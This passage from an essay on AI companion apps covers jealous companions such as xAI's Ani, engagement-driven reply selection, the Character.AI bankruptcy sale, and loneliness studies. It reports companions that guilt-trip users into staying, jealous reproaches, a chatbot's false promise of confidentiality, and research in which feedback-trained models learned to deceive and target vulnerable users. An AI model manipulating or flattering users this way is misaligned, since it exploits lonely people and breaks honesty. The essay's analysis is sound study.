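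This is good evidence that Replika isn't constantly scolding people, at least early on. But a needy question such as "Do you really love me?" could easily be labeled as curiosity or caring, so the method may miss the gentler reproaches that seem to work on users. The simulated users also averaged only 186 exchanges, too few to show what a companion does after a year. A better estimate would need complete chat histories from a random sample of long-term users, which only the companies hold.

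### Users who want jealousy and users who resist it

Some people choose a jealous companion on purpose. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Kieserman, Mai and colleagues studied 2,468 descriptions of Character.AI chatbots and 2,078 Reddit posts by the platform's users. Many of the intimate characters were dominant men, and the user played a weaker role, such as the character's assistant. The researchers compare these stories to romantic fiction and cite earlier work that found male characters such as mafia boyfriends were often "dominant, cold, high-status, and possessive". *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025), which covered 2.1 million opening messages, also found that toxic relationships were among the themes and that users were often given the less powerful role.

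When a user picks a character called "possessive boyfriend", his demand to know where they have been is part of the story. Readers enjoy jealous heroes in novels without wanting a jealous partner. But a character description shows only what its creator wanted, and the users who pick the character may want something else. Kieserman and colleagues found that some users thought the sex and violence in their role-plays went too far, while many others wanted more. Whether agreeing to a role-play makes its pressure morally acceptable is a separate question. The woman whose companion threatened suicide did not know that the character she had chosen was mentally ill.

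Users who dislike a companion's behaviour can argue with it, rewrite its character description, give its replies a thumbs-down, or send an "out of character" message, which steps outside the story to instruct the model directly. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) reports interviews with people who had used such methods against discriminatory remarks. One found that out-of-character messages produced only a temporary apology. Another got fewer such remarks after adding respect for women to the character's description, though a third warned that earlier conversations could still affect what the companion said. Jealousy may be hard to remove for the same reason, since a model that processes an old quarrel before replying can imitate it.

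Other users had little success retraining their companions. One Replika reviewer wrote that the companion kept trying to start a relationship "regardless of how often I downvote". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companions, describes a user whose female character was interested only in women. A male character kept approaching her romantically, and the user had to correct the system repeatedly. Retraining a companion takes continuing effort, and someone who is tired or lonely may find it easier to give in.

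Retraining can also look like compliance. The woman who began calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend" may have been placating a jealous companion, or she may equally have been adjusting her wording to get better replies, as people do with a search engine. An interviewer could ask whether she felt guilty when she mentioned him, or whether she began to tell the companion less about him. A yes to either question would suggest that the jealousy had affected more than her choice of words.

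## How companies build and change companions

A company can make a companion jealous by describing a jealous character in its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives along with the user's messages. It can also do so by accident when it trains the model, or selects among its replies, to keep people talking. Models also imitate the romantic partners in the text they learned from, and some users ask for jealousy or encourage it by playing along. These influences often mix, and a user who sees only the message usually can't tell them apart.

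### Ani's instructions

The best-documented jealous companion written by a company is Ani, an animated character that Elon Musk's xAI added to its Grok app in July 2025. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, Washington Post, 2026) quotes instructions that the newspaper obtained from the source code of Grok's website and verified. Under these instructions, Ani is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", expects the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and shouts expletives when she feels jealous. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* also reports that the site exposed the prompts for Ani and several other characters.

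cyoungberg, in *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, posted a longer copy of the settings on the code-sharing site GitHub. The copy is unofficial, but its lines about jealousy match the text that the Post verified. It makes Ani the user's girlfriend in a codependent relationship. If the user is rude, Ani should turn "cold and distant" and say things like "Wow, harsh", though another line has her shouting expletives instead. She should also avoid asking whether the user is comfortable with a topic. If the copy is accurate, xAI wrote some of Ani's sanctions out word for word, and ruled out a question that might have given users an easy way to object.

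For *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* (New York Times, 2025), Conger interviewed a user named Carlos, whose experience closely fits the instructions. Carlos told Ani that he was married and wanted to stop the intimate conversations, and she swore at him and expressed jealousy. He tried to reason with her that she was an AI and this was real life, but that only made things worse, and he eventually deleted the chat history.

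The prompt is strong evidence that xAI wanted Ani to be jealous, but weaker evidence of why. Former employees told the Post that Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot. The instructions for another Grok companion called for a connection that leaves users "wanting more right now". These details make a commercial motive plausible, but somebody may simply have thought that a jealous girlfriend would be fun. The lines the Post quotes from Ani's prompt give no reason for the jealousy, and xAI didn't answer either newspaper's questions.

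### How the affection score works

The Grok app also scored how users treated Ani. In cyoungberg's copy, a "romance meter" runs from 0 to 100. The app sends the conversation to a language model, which acts as a judge and decides how many points to add or take away. If the score is *s* and the judge awards *d* points, the new score is

*s′* = *s* + *d*,

presumably with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100. The judge gets different instructions as the relationship progresses.

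| What the user does | Neutral stage | Interested stage | Intimate stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets Ani | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows kindness and curiosity about her | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Talks about their own life, hardships or dreams | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Makes a light romantic comment | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Makes a sexual compliment | No set reward | No set reward | +5 to +10 |
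| Goes too far for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | No set penalty |
| Is rude or obnoxious | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −5 to −10 |
| Repeats himself or herself | No set penalty | −1 to −3 | No set penalty |

Suppose a user has 30 points, which puts him in the neutral stage, where Ani answers in a happy, curious voice. He gets 3 points for telling her that he has lost his job and 9 more for a sincere romantic comment. With 42 points, he enters the interested stage, and her voice becomes soft and light-hearted. The next evening he loses 2 points for repeating the comment, then 8 for snapping at her. That returns him to the neutral stage with 32 points, and her voice becomes less affectionate. Four more such outbursts would take him to zero, where Ani sounds sad and "downhearted".

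Most of these rules reward ordinary good manners, and a companion that puts up with any amount of abuse wouldn't obviously be better. Oddly, though, the expectations rise. A greeting is worth a point at first and nothing later. Above 60 points, the instructions for Ani's voice have her expect "better compliments" and sometimes more attention, so the user has to do more to earn the same approval.

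At level 3, the user can also ask for a more revealing outfit as a reward. This takes 200 points, but the meter stops at 100, so the points must come from a separate or cumulative count.

The meter has no rule about other partners, so Ani's jealousy comes from the system prompt. Conger, relying on online guides, reports that users also earned points for long conversations and for remembering earlier topics, but the copied rules include neither. The guides may have been based on guesses, or xAI may have used different rules at another time.

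### Choosing replies that keep people talking

A company can also get a reproachful companion without writing any reproaches, by choosing replies according to how users respond to them. The companion company Chai published an early method for this. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, added a second model, called a reward model, to a chatbot based on GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. For each candidate reply *r*, the reward model estimated

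*R*(*r*) = *P*(*y* = 1 | *r*, the conversation so far),

where *y* = 1 means that the reply was engaging. The chatbot generated four replies to every message, and the user saw only the one with the highest estimate. The chatbot itself learned nothing from this, because the reward model only chose among its replies.

People didn't have to label the replies by hand. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message afterwards, so the last reply in every conversation counted as a failure, however good it was. This penalizes gracious goodbyes, which usually end the conversation. Suppose a user writes, "I should go to bed," and the reward model predicts a 20% chance of another message after "Sleep well!" and a 50% chance after "You're leaving already?" (both figures are invented). The chatbot sends the second reply because it has the higher score. This can happen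 without anyone at the company intending to make users feel guilty, or knowing that the chatbot does so.

Irvine and colleagues also tried training the reward model on the app's "retry" button, which users press when they want a different reply. They tested three reward models and a version without one, each on a separate group of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
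|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Retention is the share of users still using the app after 30 days. In other tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. But in this comparison, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. A reply can keep someone typing because it irritates them, as when Jessie's needy plea provoked protests, and the retry button would tend to filter out such replies.

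Irvine and colleagues didn't examine whether their method favoured guilt or jealousy. In De Freitas's audit two years later, Chai's companions used manipulative farewells less often than those of the other four apps. Chai may have changed its system by then. Even so, a company's open pursuit of engagement is evidently a poor guide to how often its companions plead with users to stay.

The risk grows when companies train the model on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

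Simple arithmetic shows why training would lead there (the approval rates are invented). Suppose that an honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 70% of all users, while a manipulative one gets it from 20% of ordinary users and 95% of vulnerable ones. A model that manipulates everybody gets approval 21.5% of the time, and one that never manipulates gets 70%. A model that manipulates only the vulnerable gets

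0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 95% = 70.5%.

That is only half a percentage point better than honesty, but training favours even small gains. It would also be easy to miss. An auditor who read the chats of 100 random users would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

These users were simulated, and may be easier to fool than real people. But something similar happened with a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, because it flattered people too much. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. The episode shows that ratings can distort how a model treats people, but because flattery is a form of approval, it doesn't show that ratings would make a model act jealous and reproach them.

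### Imitating lovers and following users

A language model continues a text in a way that resembles its training data. If a user in a romantic role-play mentions dinner with an ex, a jealous reply is a likely next line, because a character in a novel might well give one. Irvine and colleagues at Chai deliberately made such imitation more likely by fine-tuning their chatbot on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland.

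Imitation would also explain clingy messages that benefit no one. Microsoft had nothing obvious to gain when its Bing chatbot told a journalist it loved him and disparaged his marriage. However, it is hard to prove that imitation produced a given message, because nobody outside the company can retrain the model without the love stories in its training data and see what changes.

General-purpose models can sound like a friend without any companion prompt, although developers can partly train this out of them. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026), a set of tests for companion-like behaviour, compares replies to a grateful user who feels that the model is the only one who truly understands them. Google's Gemma 3 answered that this "means *so* much to me" and asked what was on the user's mind. Anthropic's Claude 4 was also warm, but encouraged the user to look after their human relationships.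 One pair of replies isn't enough to rank the two companies' models.

Users then shape the companion further. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026), a customised version of Claude called Theodore describes himself as "possessive, protective, devoted". His partner, a 44-year-old woman, first used AI to count the calories in her dogs' food. They confessed their love in November 2025. Eleven months later, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in an interview that Claude can "never" be a user's partner (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei warns against AI girlfriends and boyfriends*). Her remark is better read as describing what Anthropic wants than what people do with Claude.

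Companies can also offer possessive characters as an option. Rauh and colleagues found that the companion app Linky has a category for "Yandere" characters, a Japanese term for lovers whose devotion turns obsessive or violent. The company offers the category and the user picks from it, so both the company and the user influence what the character says.

### Why intent is hard to infer

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that manipulative farewells are a design choice, because the wellbeing app Flourish didn't use any. But a company that could avoid such farewells may have left them in place without planning or even noticing them.

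An investigator could look for the cause of a companion's jealous messages by changing one thing at a time. If the messages stop when the same model runs with a neutral system prompt, the prompt was probably responsible. If they appear only after training on user feedback, that training is the likely cause. If a two-year-old account gets them but a new account doesn't, the chat history probably matters. Outsiders can run only the last test on most apps, because the company holds the prompts and the earlier versions of the model.

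Some cases also fall between planning and accident. Suppose a company tests two versions of a companion, sees that more people keep using one of them, and releases it without asking why. If people stay because that version makes them feel guilty, nobody intended the guilt, but the company chose the version for the effect the guilt had. Rauh and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a design as a deceptive pattern if it benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended. This lets outsiders judge a design more easily, though whether anyone at the company knew still matters for blame.

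### How companions make money

Rauh and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, with total revenue on course for $120 million that year. That averages about $356,000 per app, which isn't much for a business that pays for computing every time a customer sends a message. A few popular apps probably earn most of the revenue.

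The researchers also bought a subscription and some in-app currency on each of the five apps they tested, and recorded 276 instances of deceptive patterns. Many were familiar from other apps, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Others depended on the relationship:

- Replika showed the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens, and the companion expressed pleasure when the user bought it something.
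- Paradot told the user that the companion was forming memories, then asked for payment when the user tried to see them.
- Linky, Paradot and Replika assigned levels to the relationship, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy".

The researchers disagreed about whether a character's thanks for a purchase should count as a deceptive pattern. The disagreement is fair because people thank each other for presents, but the character's thanks also reward the user with approval for spending money that goes to the company.

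A company's incentives depend on how it charges. With a flat subscription, its profit from one user is roughly

*T* × (*f* − *c* × *m*),

where *T* is the number of months the user stays, *f* is the monthly fee, *m* is the number of messages per month and *c* is the cost of answering each one. Take a $20 fee and 3,000 messages a month at 0.2 cents each (invented figures). The company makes $14 a month. If the user sends 10% more messages, it makes only $13.40. If the user stays for 13 months instead of ten, the total rises from $140 to $182. A subscription business therefore profits from loyalty, and long conversations help it only if they make people stay subscribed. An app that sells advertising, or charges once the free messages run out, can profit from the talking itself. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat.

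By this reasoning, a subscription app should benefit less from delaying the end of a chat than from making users feel unable to cancel. The replies Rauh and colleagues got when they said they were leaving for good weakly support this.

### Critics and the companies' own account

*Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy* (Babu, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that this business has a basic conflict of interest. A user may need to become more independent, or to hear something unwelcome, while the company needs them to keep using the product. In the paper's account, care becomes a service and the relationship a transaction. James Muldoon and Jul Parke similarly argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity, and they call the result "cruel companionship".

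Care can be real even when it is paid for, as a good nanny's is. A therapist also earns more from a patient who never gets better, but therapists have professional duties and colleagues who may notice if they prolong treatment needlessly. The critique is strongest when a company has no comparable restraints. Babu and colleagues present the long-term harms as predictions to test, because most studies so far have been short.

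Companies describe their aims differently. Conger reports that Musk predicted AI companions would strengthen people's real-world connections and even raise the birth rate. Alex Cardinell, the founder of Nomi, told her that many of his users are divorced or widowed, and that an AI offers a safer way to explore desire because "You can withdraw consent extremely safely by just closing the app." This is true of physical safety, but closing the app may be harder when the companion begs the user to stay, as Nomi's did in Rauh and colleagues' test. Irvine and colleagues were franker about Chai's aims, and wrote that the most important thing to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is.

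A founder may sincerely want to comfort widows and also want them to renew their subscriptions. When these aims conflict, for example when a user who feels better tries to cancel, the product shows which one the company puts first.

### When the company changes the companion

A companion company can change the personalities of all its users' companions overnight, a power no outside firm has over the partners in a human couple. In early 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after Italian regulators questioned whether minors could use the app's erotic features. Conger reports that Replika blocked it for new users, but existing users also described being suddenly rejected by their companions. To them it looked like a partner's change of heart, although the company had made the decision while dealing with a regulator. Rauh and colleagues point to the users' distress as a sign of how much leverage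 such features give a company.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model behind many people's companions, from ChatGPT. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then withdrew it again in February 2026. The backlash to GPT-5 prompted *Large Language Lovers*, which combined 13 interviews and a survey of 43 people with nearly 42,000 posts and comments from a Reddit community. Participants found model updates and new safety restrictions more disruptive to their relationships than the opinions of friends, the public or their online communities.

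After the changes, some participants wrote instructions to bring back their companion's old behaviour, and others moved the companion to a rival company's chatbot. Most participants came from communities devoted to AI relationships, so they were probably more attached than the average user and better at such repairs. A lonely person without that community might not know why their companion had turned cold.

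Companies can also disappoint users by announcing a feature and then dropping it. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would support mature content for adults who verified their age. It abandoned the plan in March 2026, partly over concerns about emotional attachment and companies' power over intimate conversations.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes how users experience an unannounced update as a sudden break in the relationship. This makes a bad companion harder to fix, because a company can change its behavior quickly but users stay attached to the old personality. There were good reasons to replace GPT-4o, which flattered its users, with a less agreeable model, but people who loved their companions lost a personality they knew. If xAI rewrote Ani, its jealous companion, to be calm and undemanding, some users would be relieved, and others would probably feel that she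 had stopped caring.

### What intimate conversations tell a company

The romance meter rewarded users for talking about their hardships and dreams. Replika used a gentler method, a "diary" in the companion's name, and Rauh and colleagues thought some entries encouraged users to reveal more about themselves. Over time a companion app may collect a user's sexual tastes, the hours when they can't sleep, the names of their partners and the subjects of their quarrels. It can also record how the user responds to the companion's messages. With both kinds of record, a company could work out which users come back after an affectionate message and which after a reproachful one.

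A company wouldn't necessarily need to draw up profiles to work out which users to manipulate. In Williams and Carroll's simulations, the models learned this just by training on feedback. It is unknown whether any companion company uses its records for this purpose, and a company might also use them to notice that a user is in trouble.

Companies' own terms give them broad freedom to use and share users' data. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Nomi claimed the right to use data for "any purpose". *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), which compares the policies of romantic AI platforms, found that Grok's general privacy policy allows the company to pass on users' communications in a business transfer, such as a sale. The European version has no such provision.

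### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). It then put its business up for auction. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, compares the case to 23andMe's, the genetic-testing company that went bankrupt after a data breach. Customers of both companies had given them some of their most intimate information.

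Character.ai's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its consumer platform, with an offer worth more than $32 million. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer would get the brand, the apps, the AI models and the users' information. Disney would pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

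*Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) calls the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, a "mystery company". *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that its backer is an investment firm, Octave Advisors, whose name came out only because the judge insisted. Smirks and Pangs was incorporated one day before Character.AI put it forward as an initial bidder.

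State attorneys general objected to the sale. They say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling the data, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in a draft contract in early November. The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer.

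In its December statement, the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the sale would exclude the accounts and associated data of users under 18. This exclusion is a real concession, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18, and some teenagers lie about their age. It also may not cover what the models learned from children's chats before the sale. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built those models.

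Jones also describes a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The chatbot had no power to keep that promise, because users' secrets belong to the business and can pass to a new owner if the business is sold. Friends, by contrast, risk their friendship if they break a confidence.

The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month. For someone attached to a character, a new owner is probably better than a shutdown. But the new owner could retrain the models behind the character, and would hold a record of everything the user had confided to the character. Users who don't want the new owner to have that record would have to delete their chats, which contain most of what makes the companion theirs.

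## Dependence, loneliness and the cost of leaving

Talking to an AI companion usually makes people feel less lonely for a while. Trials over several weeks have found little lasting benefit, and the heaviest users tend to be lonelier, though loneliness may be why they use chatbots so much. Dependence matters for social pressure because someone who relies on a companion for comfort has more to lose if it acts displeased.

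### Relief after a conversation

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas, who also led the farewell research, and his colleagues. In one of its experiments, people spent 15 minutes on one of five activities, chosen at random, and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
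| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion helped about as much as the other person did, with small effects of 0.25 and 0.24 standard deviations. The drop after YouTube could be due to chance. But the groups were small, and the other person was a stranger from the same recruitment website, so the result doesn't show that a companion is as good as a friend.

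A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested whether the companion's warmth was what reduced loneliness. Everyone talked to GPT-4, but its instructions varied. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant, and didn't change significantly with a bot that could help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. The 6.6-point gap between the companion and the assistant is the more informative result, because it is easy to do better than fifteen minutes with a bot that refuses most requests. The companion also scored 71 out of 100 for making people feel heard, compared with 25 for the assistant, and this difference explained much of its advantage.

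In a week-long experiment, 314 people talked to an AI companion every day and 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Each chat lowered loneliness by about six points on average, but the relief seems to have worn off by the next day. Just before their chats, the companion group averaged 36.6, close to the average of about 36 that the study's estimates imply for the people who never chatted.

Even temporary relief can matter a lot to someone who has nobody else to talk to. Nearly a fifth of Replika's App Store reviews mentioned loneliness, and 89% of those were positive, compared with 64% of the rest. Reviewers liked being listened to, such as after a break-up. Some also liked being needed. When an older chatbot called Cleverbot told a user "But I need you", the user answered, "No one's ever needed me." Similar messages from Replika made some users feel trapped.

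### Trials lasting several weeks

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Students exchanged about eight to ten messages on average with either kind of partner, according to Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Better Off Texting Strangers Than Messaging a Chatbot*, so the difference probably isn't due to how much they wrote.

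De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) suggests that human partners have another advantage, because people benefit from making sacrifices for a partner and a chatbot has no real needs to meet. If so, a companion that demands sacrifices takes something from the user without providing this benefit.

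Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with three weeks of word games. The chats had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chats, which counts against the idea that companion chatbots create dependence in everyone who tries them.

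*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 adults. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

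These assignments made small differences. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less emotionally dependent, with less need for the chatbot and less distress at being apart from it. Both voices were associated with less loneliness and less dependence than text. However, the analysis adjusted for the time people spent chatting, which can distort the estimated effects because the assignments also changed that time. People with the expressive voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text.

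The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable by the end. The trial didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so this is a correlation, and someone having a miserable month may have talked to it more. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

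### Wanting the AI more and liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did randomly assign how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings researchers can alter. Inside the model, they identified a pattern of activity, *v*, that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour such as joking, simulating emotion and claiming to have lived experience. They then changed the model's normal activity, *h*, to

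*h′* = *h* + λ*v*.

The chatbot tried hardest to bond with users at λ = 1, behaved normally at λ = 0, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the main trial talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet people felt sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), while the most eager version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3 on the same scale.

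People felt a little better right after talking to a relationship-seeking version of the AI, but a month of such conversations had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health. Those assigned to discuss emotional topics had marginally worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) at the end than those who discussed politics.

The researchers were most concerned about the 23% of participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less. They expressed the added risk as a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must be exposed for one more person to be affected:

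NNH = 1 ÷ (*p*<sub>warm</sub> − *p*<sub>cold</sub>),

where each *p* is the share of people who show this pattern. The result was 23, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. For relationship-seeking versions combined with emotional topics, it was 11. These figures also imply that about a fifth of people showed the pattern even with the cold versions, so it is much milder than addiction. The largest group, 45%, came to like the AI more and want it more.

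### Longer studies and different kinds of users

Studies lasting a year can show slower changes, but researchers can't assign people in them to have a companion. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Increases in social chatbot use predicted greater emotional isolation later, and feeling less connected to others predicted more chatbot use later. This suggests that chatbot use and isolation reinforce each other. But the study measured isolation with a single question, and chatbot use didn't predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn warn against strong conclusions because their analysis was exploratory.

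Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start didn't directly predict lower wellbeing, but people who were still heavy users a year later had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. The estimated effect through time with others is the product of two links:

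−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense would have wellbeing only 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. The researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether people replaced friends with the chatbot or turned to it because they had none.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to give up AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 regular ChatGPT users stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group and saw more people in person. Some participants had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

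But 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the trial provides little evidence about giving up a beloved companion. It also included only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who would have found it hardest to stop.

A survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, had a more favourable result. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) found that the 168 who used AI for companionship were less lonely than the others, after adjusting for health, household and other circumstances. The difference was 1.6 points on a short loneliness scale for people with relatively few social ties and 0.7 points for people with many. Among the companionship users, however, each additional point of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 more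 points of loneliness.

Another survey seems to suggest the opposite. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on 1,131 Character.AI users. Among those with few friends and relatives to confide in, intense use was associated with poor wellbeing. But that survey covered only chatbot users, while the Guangzhou survey mainly compared users with non-users. An isolated person could be better off with some AI companionship than with none, and still do worse as it takes up more of their life. Neither survey can establish this, because both questioned people only once.

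### How relief and harm can both be real

Most of the short experiments measured how people felt straight after a chat, while the longer studies measured how they felt in general. Suppose a nightly chat lowers a user's loneliness by six points until morning, but seeing friends less raises their underlying loneliness by 0.1 points a day (the second figure is invented). After 60 days, the chat would only bring them back to their original level of loneliness. Skipping it would still leave them six points lonelier that evening, so they would have a good reason to chat every night even though the habit was making them worse off.

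The effects of a chatbot also depend on how it is used. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) reviews an experiment with 2,936 Americans in which structured chatbot exercises, such as practising gratitude, improved mood and in most cases made people keener to seek human therapy. A companion that tells users they always have it may have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues' review also found the strongest evidence of short-term benefit for therapeutic chatbots, while evidence on whether open-ended companions bring lasting relief is still emerging.

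The same person can also benefit from a companion AI and be dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes users whom earlier researchers called "satisfied dependents". They were less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use. A satisfaction survey would count them as a success for the product but wouldn't show how hard they would find it to leave.

### Why dependence could make pressure work

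How much a person loses by leaving a companion depends on their other sources of comfort. If an evening's chat provides comfort *b* and the best alternative provides *a*, losing the companion means losing *b* − *a*. If the chat provides 6 units, someone who could ring a friend and get 5 loses only 1, while someone with nobody to ring loses all 6. A companion that turns cold after an argument therefore puts far more pressure on the second person, even if it says the same words to both. In the earlier model of compliance, the hurt *s* would be larger for that person.

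De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship. Fang and colleagues found that people who thought the chatbot shared their emotions tended to be more dependent on it, which fits De Freitas's idea that users who leave feel they are abandoning someone in need.

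Dependence doesn't necessarily make people obedient. A companion app is available at any hour, so a user who ignores its plea tonight can expect a warm welcome tomorrow. Psychologists call an attachment secure when a person trusts that support will be there, and secure attachment normally makes it easier to leave and do other things. Pressure should work better on users who fear that the companion might reject them or that its personality might change. Companies can create that fear when they release an update that alters a companion's personality.

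No study has directly tested whether lonely or dependent users comply more with a companion's reproaches, so De Freitas's idea that attachment strengthens guilt appeals is still a prediction. The closest evidence comes from the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. After a month of conversations, 44% did so. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in the second group. If people said goodbye only out of automatic politeness, the rate should have fallen as the novelty wore off. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month or the single conversation. The AI also hadn't reproached anyone for leaving, so the goodbyes show attachment or courtesy rather than compliance.

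Because researchers can't assign people to be lonely, they could instead give some lonely people an alternative to their AI companion. Everyone in the trial would get a companion for a month, and half would also get a human texting partner, like the students in the two-week trial. At the end, each companion would ask its user for a small, tedious favour and express hurt if they refused. If having few alternatives makes people more likely to give in to pressure, those with a texting partner should refuse more often.

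### Teenagers, bereaved people and people in crisis

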